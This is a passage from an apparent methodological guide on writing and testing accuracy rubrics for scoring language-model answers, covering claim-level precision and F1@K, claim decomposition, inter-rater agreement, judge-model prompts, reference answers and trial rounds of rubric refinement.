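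Precision favours short answers, like the one-claim reply about the year of the Port Ansel rise, which scored 100%. SAFE introduced a measure called F1 at K, which VeriScore also uses, to reward answers that supply enough facts. If an answer has $N$ claims, $S$ of them supported, and a good answer should have $K$ supported claims, then

$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

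The score is zero if no claim is supported. For an answer with fewer than $K$ supported claims, the formula simplifies to $2S/(N+K)$. With $K = 6$, the Port Ansel answer, which has three of its four claims supported, scores $6/10 = 0.60$, and the one-claim answer scores $2/7 = 0.29$.

The choice of $K$ can matter as much as the choice of model. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that, on SAFE's test questions, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1 of only 73.5% at $K = 64$. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1 at that setting, 95.0%, but its F1 fell to 66.4% at $K = 178$.

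Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims extracted from all the tested models' answers, so adding a model to the comparison can change the other models' scores. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) also uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the judge, but sets $K$ to the median number of *supported* claims, which is a lower threshold. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) objects that a median doesn't reflect how many facts a complete answer would contain, and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately.

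F1 at K also rewards padding, for the same reason that SimpleQA's harmonic mean rewards guessing. When an answer has fewer than $K$ supported claims, adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being correct is more than half the current score. That threshold is 30% for the Port Ansel answer, so the model would gain from adding claims that are probably false. The measure also doesn't account for whether the extra facts are the ones the user needed. *Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses this by collecting reference facts from outside sources and checking which of them the answer covers, much as GAMUT does with its checklists.

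### How splitting and filtering change the result

With claim-level scoring, raters A and B still disagree about the Port Ansel answer, but now over the rules for which claims to count.

| Rule | Supported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out (e) and (f), accept (d) | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Leave out (e) and (f), count (d) as an error | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Leave out (f), accept (d), count (e) as unsupported | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |
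| Count all six and reject (d), (e) and (f) | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |

Rater A would apply the first rule and rater B the last.

How an answer is split can also change its score. If the splitter added "Port Ansel has a minimum wage" and "Port Ansel has restaurants", precision under the first rule would rise to 5/6, although the answer hadn't changed. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as an "indivisible minimal fact", but Metropolitansky and Larson doubt that splitting has a clear endpoint. They show that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split until one of the claims is "California exists".

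In practice, methods differ in how finely they split sentences. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared several on a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death, and none separated the day, month and year. A wrong date would count as one false claim under those methods and up to three under a finer split. The rewriting step can also multiply errors. If the Port Ansel rise had actually come in 2020 and the rewriter had put "2021" into every claim, a strict judge would reject all of them for one mistake.

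Metropolitansky and Larson ran four methods on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. Three annotators had already marked which sentences contained a factual claim.

| Method | Claims extracted | Factual sentences used | Other sentences skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 68% | 98% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 94% | 88% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 99.5% | 7% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 99.6% | 3% |

(DnD splits and rewrites in a single prompt. The claim counts leave out about 4% of the total.) Claimify's developers designed this test, and one of them was among the annotators, which is a reason for some caution about Claimify's lead. But the gaps in the last column are too large for that to explain. A precision of 80% would describe quite different sets of claims depending on whether it came from VeriScore or DnD.

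The annotators also found it hard to distinguish factual sentences from other sentences. Their alpha was 0.44 in the first practice round and reached 0.72 only after they discussed their disagreements.

Filtering out irrelevant facts would change FActScore's published results. Its annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant, and judging by the published percentages, such facts counted against the model. Without them, PerplexityAI's score would rise from 71.5% to about 85%, and ChatGPT's from 58% to about 65%. PerplexityAI gains more because it often copied irrelevant search results into its biographies. It is debatable whether this is a factual error, but it accounts for a good part of the system's apparent inaccuracy.

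Rubric designers must also choose whether to separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims on which it is inconclusive. VeriScore labels both "unsupported". When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the evidence supported 55%, contradicted 3% and was inconclusive for 42%. More than 90% of the "unsupported" claims had therefore not been shown to be false.

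People who share guidelines can split text quite consistently. In *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026), annotators of health videos reached 92% agreement, not corrected for chance, on splitting statements into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers reviewed 410 claims from an automatic splitter and found one that misrepresented the answer and 13 that didn't make sense alone. Spotting missing claims seems harder. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), two annotators' ratings of the quality of extracted claims correlated at 0.74, but their counts of missing claims at 0.58. Splitting is probably a larger problem between projects that use different methods than between two raters on one project.

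### Whether people agree more on smaller units

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, tested this on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Three annotators gave each summary an overall score for faithfulness to its source. Three annotators also judged every clause as faithful or not, and the share of faithful clauses became the summary's score. The table shows the standard deviation of annotators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

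| Summaries | Overall score | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The two kinds of scores differed in more than the unit. Annotators marked each clause yes or no, but the overall scores for biomedical articles used five levels, and those for stories came from an earlier study with other annotators and a 100-point scale. A smaller spread also doesn't prove higher reliability, because clause scoring might push all summaries towards similar scores. Krishna and colleagues answer this second concern well, since pushing scores together would not have improved a correlation, and on the biomedical summaries the clause scores let them estimate how well automatic metrics correlated with human scores much more precisely (an average uncertainty of 0.15, against 0.35).

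Much of the gain probably comes from averaging. An annotator who misjudges one clause out of twenty moves the score by five points out of 100, while one step on a five-level scale moves it by at least twenty. When Krishna and colleagues used half the clauses, the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30% to 40%. If errors were independent, it would rise by about 41%. On the biomedical summaries, overall scores varied less between annotators than clause-based scores did when annotators judged 30% of the clauses or fewer.

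Scoring only half the clauses ranked the summaries much as scoring all of them did (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89), which could save a lot of work. The two methods also ranked the summarisation systems in the same order, so a team that only wants to know which system is best may not need clause scores, unless the systems are close.

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, had crowd workers judge whole summaries but varied the question. Workers either rated each summary or picked the most and least consistent of four summaries of the same article. In one version of the second task, they also said how far apart those two were. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was as follows.

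| Task | CNN/DailyMail summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate on five levels | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Rate on ten levels | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Pick best and worst | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Pick both and rate the gap | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Most of the CNN/DailyMail summaries were accurate, so ratings on the five-level scale clustered at 4 and 5. Having to pick the best and worst summaries made workers look for differences. But a ranking doesn't show how accurate an answer is, because one of the four summaries will rank first even if all four are bad.

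Tang and colleagues also had 43 workers repeat their work a week later. The workers' five-level ratings changed by 0.92 levels on average, so a good deal of the disagreement on whole summaries comes from individual raters being inconsistent over time.

Raters agree much more when they judge single claims. Fleiss' kappa was 0.73 for Song and colleagues' annotators, on 50 claims that all three checked, and 0.71 for Krishna and colleagues' annotators, on clauses, half of which contained planted errors. However, these raters were better prepared than Tang and colleagues' crowd workers, and planted errors may be easy to spot.

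### Criteria written by physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, also uses small units, in this case criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed its 5,000 health conversations with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a judge model checks whether the response meets it. Because the criteria describe what a response should do, they can penalise omissions, which precision can't.

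OpenAI tested agreement on a narrower set of 34 criteria that apply to many conversations and cover matters such as emergency referrals and asking for missing context. Physicians agreed with one another, and with the judge model GPT-4.1, at similar rates of 55% to 75%. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed the data, 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so they would often agree by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is only about 0.36.

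So a small unit and a two-level scale don't guarantee agreement. Differences in physicians' strictness explain little of the disagreement, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. The criteria often call for judgement. Three language models classified 70% of them as normative, meaning that they concern what a response ought to do, but whether a criterion was normative explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

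Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians split on 28% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13% of cases with no uncertainty and 13% of cases in which medicine has no settled answer. Physicians may have filled the gaps with different assumptions about the patient, much as A and B did with the gaps in their rubric. But missing information explains only about 3% of the variation. No physician was asked to judge the same case twice, so much of the rest could come from individual physicians judging inconsistently.

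GPT-4.1's macro F1 against the physicians was 0.71. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.70 for a newer judge, Gemma-4-31B, compared with 0.67 for physicians scored against their colleagues. The judge therefore matches physicians about as well as they match each other, but this doesn't show that its ratings are correct.

Agreement on other medical rubrics depends on the material. Two physicians had a kappa of 0.51 on 911 judgements in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about Chinese medical answers. Macro F1 fell below 0.6 in 5% to 7% of cases for the three models whose answers produced the most agreement, but in more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement measured on one model's answers may therefore not hold for another's.

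### When splitting makes a judge model less accurate

The evidence for scoring smaller units comes mostly from human raters. The RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested judge models and found that a single prompt containing the whole rubric usually beat more elaborate methods. It recommends the single prompt as the default.

For essays and harmful requests, a language model split the rubric into weighted subcriteria. For the two biology tasks, the judge checked one rubric item at a time. The errors below are averages over the five judge models.

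| Task | Whole rubric in one prompt | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.13 | 0.16 (subcriteria) |
| Whether a model complied with harmful requests | 0.12 | 0.26 (subcriteria) |
| Written biology answers | 0.17 | 0.15 (item by item) |
| Ordering DNA through a supplier's software | 0.06 | 0.09 (item by item) |

None of these tasks consists of checking an answer's claims against evidence. The closest is the written biology test, where experts listed between one and 22 things that each answer should contain. Splitting did slightly better on average in this test. It helped the three weaker judges and slightly hurt GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, although with only 48 answers, most of these differences could be chance. The single prompt already contained the itemised list, so the test compared one model call with many using the same criteria.

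The two tasks on which subcriteria did badly seem ill-suited to them. The experts gave each essay one holistic score, so a judge that also scores holistically has an advantage. For harmful requests, the reference was the number of people, out of three, who thought the model had complied. Compliance is close to yes-or-no, but a weighted average of nine subcriteria will often fall in the middle of the scale. The weights also came from synthetic examples, which may not have resembled the real ones.

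The error measure is the average distance between the judge's score and the experts', rescaled so that tasks with different ranges are comparable. It doesn't correct for chance. Suppose experts gave half of a set of essays a 3 and the other half a 4, on a scale from 1 to 6. A judge that gave every essay 3.5 would be off by half a level, or a tenth of the range. That is a smaller error than any judge in the study had on essays, even though the scores would be useless for telling the essays apart.

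The report's main result is that a single rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points. The baselines were weaker judge models that also used a single rubric, so the reduction shows the benefit of a better model rather than of using a single rubric.

The RAND results don't contradict *LongEval*, because Krishna and colleagues measured how much people differ from one another, while Dev and colleagues measured how far models are from experts. The RAND results are a good reason not to assume that splitting a rubric will improve a judge model, particularly when it is grading a single overall quality. They provide little evidence on whether to check factual claims separately. All five judge models predate GPT-5, and none was a reasoning model.

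### How small errors add up

Suppose an answer makes 40 claims, about as many as PerplexityAI's biographies did, and all of them are true. A judge that labels each claim correctly 95% of the time will on average give the answer a precision of 95%, with a standard deviation of about three points. Two such judges would usually give similar scores. But the chance that a judge accepts all 40 claims is $0.95^{40}$, or 13%, so under a rubric that fails an answer for *any* error, the judge would fail this one 87% of the time.

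Averaging removes only the random part of the error. If the judge correctly labels 95% of true claims and 95% of false ones, an answer whose true precision is $P$ gets an average score of $0.05 + 0.9P$. Very accurate answers therefore score too low, very inaccurate ones score too high, and the gap between any two models shrinks by a tenth. Two judges with the same error rates would agree closely even though their scores are slightly wrong.

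Every step adds errors. If each of the first five steps handles 97% of claims properly and the failures are independent, only 86% of claims get through without a mistake. Not every mistake changes the verdict. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John Smith defends regulation of electric vehicles on a podcast. If the claim becomes "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find him opposing regulation elsewhere. To measure how often missing context changes the verdict, they compared the verdict on each claim with the verdict on a version that included as much context as possible. With Google Search, the two differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and about 12% to 13% of the other methods' claims. Some of those verdicts probably changed because the second search returned different pages.

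### Giving serious errors more weight

When every claim counts equally, a long answer can score well despite a serious error. For example, a model that answers "nine" when asked how many planets the solar system has, then adds 20 correct facts about planets, will have a precision of about 95%.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 6,733 questions. GPT-4o answered each question in a paragraph, then changed the most important fact. It also labelled each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question. These are the results for questions with a single answer.

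| Measure | Original answers | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on all claims (FActScore) | 82.6% | 76.6% |
| Precision on vital claims | 72.8% | 48.7% |
| Answers with any vital claim unsupported | 45.0% | 89.5% |

The drops are roughly as large as the claim counts would suggest. The falsified answers had about 22 claims each, of which fewer than five were vital, so one false claim should lower the score by about 4.5 points in the first row and 22 in the second. On open-ended requests, such as requests for a biography, vital precision fell by only seven points. Those answers had nearly 12 vital claims each, and it's less clear which facts in a biography matter most.

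The last row separates the two sets of answers best, but the judge flagged 45% of the originals. Some of these must have contained real errors, and others were probably false alarms. Even a judge that wrongly rejects only 5% of true claims would flag about a fifth of flawless answers with four or five vital claims.

A less drastic option is to weight the claims, as ResearchRubrics does with its criteria. Precision is then the total weight of the supported claims divided by the total weight of all claims. Giving claim (c), the number of workers, three times the weight of each of the other Port Ansel claims lowers precision under the first rule from 0.75 to 0.50.

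The weights are hard to choose. *MAD-Fact* collects reference answers from several models and gives more weight to claims that appear in more of them. This measures how often a fact appears in the models' answers, which may differ from how much harm an error would do. A warning about a rare drug interaction, for example, might appear in only one reference answer and so get little weight. Krishna and colleagues, who weighted all clauses equally, point out that importance varies between subjects and depends on what the reader wants. Wanner and colleagues leave the choice of weights open, and the same model that wrote and judged their answers also produced their importance labels.

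Weights also make scores noisier because fewer judgements decide the result. If 4 of 40 claims have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 1, random errors affect the score about as much as they would with 13 equally weighted claims. Raters who agree that a claim is false may also disagree about how serious the error is.

For most purposes, it is probably better to report ordinary precision alongside the share of answers with a serious error. The rubric should define what counts as serious for the subject, such as a wrong dose or a wrong answer to the question asked. A second rater could then check every answer flagged for a serious error, which takes much less work than checking every claim twice and would catch many false alarms.

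## Writing the descriptors and examples

Raters can be left guessing what each level of a rubric requires even when the number of levels and the scored unit are sensible. Each descriptor should name features that two raters can both observe, such as a figure that differs from the source. Every response should fit the descriptor for exactly one level.

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) uses a five-level scale, taken from an existing dataset, to score the "logicality" of stories. A story gets a 2 if "one or two things make sense" but it is generally very absurd, a 3 if it "roughly makes sense", and a 4 if it "largely makes sense, except one or two things". The wording doesn't distinguish "roughly" from "largely", and a story with four events, two of them absurd, could plausibly get any of these three scores.

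The human guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024), which cover short answers graded against a reference, are much easier to apply. If the reference is "December 20", then "December" is incorrect, while "December 20, in Paris" is correct unless the addition is wrong. Raters don't have to decide for themselves how specific an answer must be. Those who lack the knowledge to judge an answer can mark it "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect", which sends it for further review.

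### Rewriting a vague accuracy scale

Raters A and B gave the Port Ansel answer a 4 and a 2 on a scale that had no rule for the wrong number of workers (c) or the misleading statement about restaurant jobs (d). "Mostly accurate" could mean that more than half of the claims are right, or that all the important ones are. A replacement needs some definitions before it needs levels:

- A claim is false if the source contradicts it. Quantities other than dates may differ from the source by up to 5%.
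- A claim is misleading if it is true but the rater can write down a false conclusion that it invites, along with a fact from the source that corrects it.
- A mistake counts once, even if several claims repeat it.
- Value judgements and claims on which the evidence is divided don't count. (This leaves out (e) and (f).)

The rater then starts at level 1 and stops at the first descriptor that fits.

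| Level | Vague descriptor | Rewritten descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wholly inaccurate | At least half of the claims are false |
| 2 | Mostly inaccurate | Two or more claims are false |
| 3 | An even mix | One claim is false |
| 4 | Mostly accurate | No claim is false, but at least one is misleading |
| 5 | Wholly accurate | No claim is false or misleading |

Claim (c) is false, because 40,000 is 60% more than 25,000. Claim (d) is misleading, because it omits the region's 6% growth, which would correct the impression it gives. One of the four claims that count is false, so A and B should both give a 3. Correcting (c) would raise the answer to a 4, and also adding the regional figure to (d) would raise it to a 5.

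Without the exception for dates, an answer that put the wage rise in 1930 would pass, because 1930 is within 5% of 2021. Raters need the instruction to start at level 1 because an answer with two claims, one of them false, would otherwise fit both level 1 and level 3. Even with these rules, no level suits an answer with no checkable claims, so it needs a separate verdict.

The rewritten scale also involves choices that some people will dislike. One false claim lowers the score more than any number of misleading ones, which a news organisation might not accept. An answer with two false claims out of 40 gets the same score as one with two out of five. Under the vague scale, each rater had to make these choices individually.

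### Examples and added context

Examples show raters how the descriptors apply to real responses. The scoring guidelines for one widely used set of student essays call for two or three sample essays at each level, all typical rather than borderline. An accuracy rubric probably needs some borderline examples too, since raters disagree on borderline responses. In *AuthTrace* (2026), an annotator and a judge model scored 200 items from 0 to 3, and they disagreed mainly on whether partly correct items deserved a 1 or a 2.

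Huynh and colleagues tested how examples and other rubric edits affect judge models' agreement with human scores. They used student essays on three topics and 250 model responses to 50 instructions, all of which people had already scored. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored the same texts using either the original rubric or an edited one. Some rubrics were holistic and others analytic. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order each pair of texts. It is 1 if the raters order every pair the same way and −1 if they order every pair oppositely. Tau suits this purpose because a judge model can rank texts as people do while using a narrower part of the scale.

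For the analytic rubrics, the judge received either all the criteria in one request, each criterion in a separate request, or each criterion in a separate request with three scored examples and any available background on the task. The essay figures below are averages over 13 criteria.

| Task and judge model | All criteria together | Each criterion separately | Separately, with examples and context |
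|---|---|---|---|
| Essays: GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Essays: Llama 3.1 70B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Instruction-following: GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Instruction-following: Llama 3.1 70B | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

On the essays, the examples and context helped GPT-4o, while the separate requests helped Llama. For Llama, adding examples and context significantly lowered agreement on three of the five criteria for one essay topic. Separate requests reduce position bias, which is the effect of a criterion's place in the list on its score. They made the biggest difference on instruction-following, where both models leaned heavily towards "yes" when given all the questions at once.

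Examples had almost no effect on the analytic scores for instruction-following. Huynh and colleagues point out that those examples came with different questions from the ones the judge had to answer, whereas the essay examples were on the same topic as the essay being scored. If that is the reason, an accuracy rubric for answers about economic policy should take its examples from such answers, because a worked example about a footballer's date of birth may not help anyone score (d).

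The evidence that complexity lowers agreement is weaker. With holistic rubrics, GPT-4o's tau was 0.44 on the essay topic whose rubric combined the most qualities, compared with 0.70 and 0.63 on the two topics with simpler rubrics. But the topics also differed in other ways, including the kind of writing they required.

The method of combining analytic scores also matters. To compare analytic with holistic scores, Huynh and colleagues counted one essay as better than another only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. Under this conservative rule, an essay that scores lower on spelling does not count as better, even if it scores higher on every other criterion. On the topic with the complex rubric, tau between people's holistic scores and GPT-4o's combined analytic scores was at most 0.40.

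Neither task is fact-checking, and only the judge models saw the edited rubrics. The gains therefore show that the models' scores moved closer to a fixed set of human scores, but not whether the same edits would make people agree more with one another. Better wording can also help less when people disagree about the texts themselves. On the holistic instruction-following scores, GPT-4o's tau was 0.79 for responses on which all three annotators agreed and 0.22 for those on which all three differed.

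Sharma and colleagues tested two changes to the wording of ResearchRubrics, whose criteria include factual grounding. Adding a few short examples in brackets to a criterion, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, raised macro F1 between the judge and human raters by 1.2 to 3.6 points. Having a language model rewrite the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples lowered macro F1 by 15 to 22 points.

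In the second result, macro F1 with two verdicts fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, when a judge guessing at random would get about 0.50. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting shifted the criteria's meaning and emphasis. That seems likely, because the people had marked the reports against the original criteria. If "gives the year of the rise" became "gives the year of the rise and explains its legislative background", the Port Ansel answer would go from a pass to a fail, and the judge would be right under the rewritten criterion. The test is a good reason to have a person check any machine-written criteria. It doesn't show that long criteria are bad in themselves, since the rewriting changed the content as well as the length.

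### How much detail judge models need

Several studies suggest that strong judge models need few instructions. Murugadoss and colleagues tested judge models that are now old on 34 criteria from eight datasets, giving them either a criterion's name or a full rubric with a definition and a descriptor for each level. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human scores was 0.468 with the name alone and 0.469 with the full rubric. The full rubric raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.352 for the smaller Llama 3 8B but lowered it from 0.367 to 0.334 for Phi-3 Medium. On groundedness, one of the criteria closest to factual accuracy, the full rubric lowered GPT-4 Turbo's correlation from 0.365 to 0.318.

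*Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) compared a 375-word rubric, a 78-word version and no rubric on 12,100 essays by learners of English. For three of four small judge models, either rubric was better than none, but the long one beat the short one by less than 0.01 in quadratic weighted kappa, if at all. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, got worse as the rubric got longer because it gave increasingly high scores.

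This test may have missed some of the long rubric's benefit. The judges scored on a scale from 0 to 5, but the dataset had only three levels of expert rating, so Yoshida merged everything above 3 into "high" and everything below 3 into "low". If the longer descriptors helped a judge tell a 4 from a 5, that improvement would not appear in the results.

Descriptors for the middle levels may be the least necessary. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) removed descriptors from five-level rubrics for a range of general tasks. Describing only levels 1 and 5 gave about the same correlation with human scores as describing all five. That may be enough for ranking models by average score, but a team that wants to report how many answers reached level 4 needs to define level 4.

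Some designers have been unable to write the middle descriptors. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that dividing certain criteria into five levels made the distinctions so fine that even experts would have struggled to score responses accurately, so the developers switched to yes-or-no rubrics. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use long-term memories, has five levels for two kinds of harm but only three for helpful use of a memory, partly because finer distinctions were hard to validate in a pilot. Trying to write the descriptors is therefore an easy way to find out how many levels a criterion can support, because raters are unlikely to find a difference between a 3 and a 4 that nobody can describe.

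*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) is the most recent test and the most relevant to factual accuracy. Ten judge models marked 600 answers to very difficult questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer supplied. The shortest prompt gave a minimal instruction, while the longest added detailed rules, a step-by-step procedure and 14 worked examples. Varying the prompt changed the judges' accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on average, and they were right 96.5% of the time overall.

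The kind of mistake changed much more. With the short prompt, 81% of the judges' errors were wrong answers that they passed, compared with 52% for the long prompt. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors in 600 answers. The short prompt would produce about 17 false passes and four false fails, and the long prompt about 11 false passes and ten false fails. The model being tested would score two percentage points lower with the long prompt, even though the judge was equally accurate with both.

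Some of this strictness comes from the content of the rules. The long prompt told judges to fail an answer if any part was missing, or if the reasoning contained a critical error, even when the final answer looked right. Those are decisions about what counts as correct, and a judge with the short prompt would have had to guess them. (The 96.5% is also a little flattering. For the 553 answers on which at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the majority verdict as the truth.)

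These studies suggest that detail is most useful when it records a decision the judge couldn't otherwise infer. A strong model can usually recognize a fluent essay or a correct date already, so a paragraph explaining either adds little. But it can't determine on its own whether the team allows a 5% error, or whether an answer should lose a point for (d). Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a similar pattern when judges rated sentences. Longer prompts made almost no difference to ratings of positive or negative tone, but brought ratings of toxicity, which people agree on less, closer to the human average.

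### The evidence that raters work from

A clear descriptor can't replace knowledge of the facts. If a rater is unsure who wrote a quotation, better wording can clarify how to record that doubt, but the rater needs evidence to resolve it.

Yamauchi and colleagues compared descriptors with examples by removing the criteria and their descriptors, a reference answer that showed what a top score looked like, or both. The table shows how well the judge models' scores correlated with human scores.

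| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Criteria only | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Reference answer only | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Neither | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The criteria mattered somewhat more than the reference answer, but each partly made up for the absence of the other. A reference answer added 0.03 for GPT-4o when it already had the criteria, and 0.10 when it didn't. These were general tasks such as reasoning and following instructions. The reference would probably matter more for checking facts, because a judge can't infer from a descriptor how many workers a wage rise covered.

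GPT-4o's agreement with itself hardly changed in this experiment. Across five runs, alpha was 0.91 with the criteria and the reference and 0.90 with neither. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a judge model has to apply one interpretation to a borderline case even when its rubric is fairly detailed. If it applies the same one every time, a vague rubric will look reliable. A team that checked only its judge's self-consistency would have missed the drop in the judge's correlation with people from 0.67 to 0.49.

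Two other studies found large benefits from references. In *RAVEL* (2026), a judge model scored pairs of texts, and the researchers compared its preferences with those of human raters. Removing the reference text reduced agreement more than removing the rubric did. On one of the four writing tasks, the judge without a reference matched people only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that judge models agreed with one another 81.4% of the time when they had a reference, compared with 76.6% for a baseline without one. Weaker judges gained the most in accuracy.

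Judge models don't always follow the reference answer they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 judge models to grade strictly by the reference supplied. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at this task fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was a plausible one. GPT-4o often rejected answers that matched the reference because its own answer was different. More detailed instructions did not solve the problem. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than three percentage points on every dataset.

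A judge model that ignores absurd reference answers may also reject correct ones when its own knowledge is out of date. For example, a model trained before Sweden joined NATO might mark "32 members" wrong even when the reference gives that figure. A judge that follows the reference more closely will carry any mistake in it into the scores. Rubric writers therefore need to check and date the reference answers, and test whether the judge follows them.

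The evidence also has to include everything raters need to apply the descriptors. For the Port Ansel answer, it should include restaurant employment in the surrounding region as well as in the city. A rater who has only the city's 2% figure can confirm that (d) is true but can't tell that it is misleading, however clear the descriptor is.

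## Refining a rubric through trial rounds

Even a carefully worded rubric misses cases its writers didn't foresee. The rewritten Port Ansel scale asks raters to write down the false conclusion that a misleading claim could lead readers to, but raters could still disagree about whether any reader would draw it. The surest way to find such gaps is to have people score real answers with the draft and see where they disagree.

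### From a draft to a frozen rubric

A reasonable procedure has seven steps.

1. Draft the rubric, with its examples and evidence.
2. Have two raters score the same sample of answers separately, with a one-sentence reason for each score.
3. Calculate agreement, and count the disagreements between each pair of levels.
4. Read the disputed answers with the raters and work out what divided them.
5. Change the rule, descriptor or evidence responsible.
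6. Have the raters score a fresh sample, and repeat steps 3 to 5 if necessary.
7. Freeze the rubric and start the real rating.

In *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2026), two experts judged 249 replies from CodeHelp, a chatbot that helps programming students, on five criteria that included the accuracy of its guidance. They first practised on 20 exchanges, met to resolve ambiguities, and added the disputed cases to their set of examples. They checked in again halfway through the real rating. The analysis used each expert's original verdicts, even where they differed.

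Agreement has to be calculated from these original verdicts, because two raters who discuss every dispute can reach 100% agreement even with a useless rubric. Later raters will have to apply the rubric without the benefit of that discussion. A team may still prefer to publish the scores that the raters settled on together, which could well be more accurate, as long as it calculates agreement from the verdicts given before the discussion.

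The fresh sample guards against rules that fit only the answers that prompted them. Suppose the designer of the three-level scale in the earlier 100-answer example wrote a separate exception for each of the 24 answers that one rater called "partly accurate" and the other "accurate". Kappa would rise from 0.48 to 0.87 on those 100 answers but stay at about 0.48 on new answers, where none of the exceptions applied. Raters also remember the answers they argued about, which could raise agreement if they scored the same answers again.

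Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, developed a list of common rubric faults using 85 rubrics split into four batches. Three experts wrote free comments on the first batch, and these became a draft list. They then applied the list to the next batch, noted what it missed or confused, revised it and repeated the process with a new batch. They stopped when new rubrics no longer led them to add faults or change the list substantially. This stopping rule is sensible for an accuracy rubric too, since agreement can level off while raters are still discovering new kinds of dispute.

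Raters can find an ambiguous rule by scoring a small sample, but the sample gives only an imprecise estimate of their agreement. With 20 answers, a kappa of 0.48 has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.15 to 0.81.

It also helps to count the decisions a change makes worse. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge model on chemistry answers that people had marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. They took five worked examples from one set of answers and tested their effect on another. The examples raised accuracy on 819 decisions from 78.0% to 80.7%, the net result of 54 decisions that improved and 32 that got worse. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss those 32, which are the best clue to what the next revision should fix.

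### A clearer rule compared with fewer levels

In the 100-answer example, 24 of the 32 disagreements were between "partly accurate" and "accurate", and each rater gave the lower level in 12 of them. If rater 1 had given the lower level every time, the likely cause would be that rater 1 was stricter or read one rule differently. An even split suggests that neither rater applies the rule consistently, or that the rubric has two ambiguities, one leading rater 1 to score lower and the other leading rater 2 to do so. The designer has to read the answers and the raters' reasons to find out which.

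Suppose 12 of the 24 answers contain a true statement that only one rater considered misleading, six for each rater. The designer adds a rule that raters can call a true statement misleading only if they can write down a false conclusion that readers might draw from it. Both raters can do this for six of the answers, which they both mark "partly accurate". Neither can for the other six, which they both mark "accurate". Each rater's totals for the two labels stay the same.

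| | Rater 2: inaccurate | Rater 2: partly accurate | Rater 2: accurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: inaccurate | 16 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Rater 1: partly accurate | 4 | 20 | 6 | 30 |
| Rater 1: accurate | 0 | 6 | 44 | 50 |
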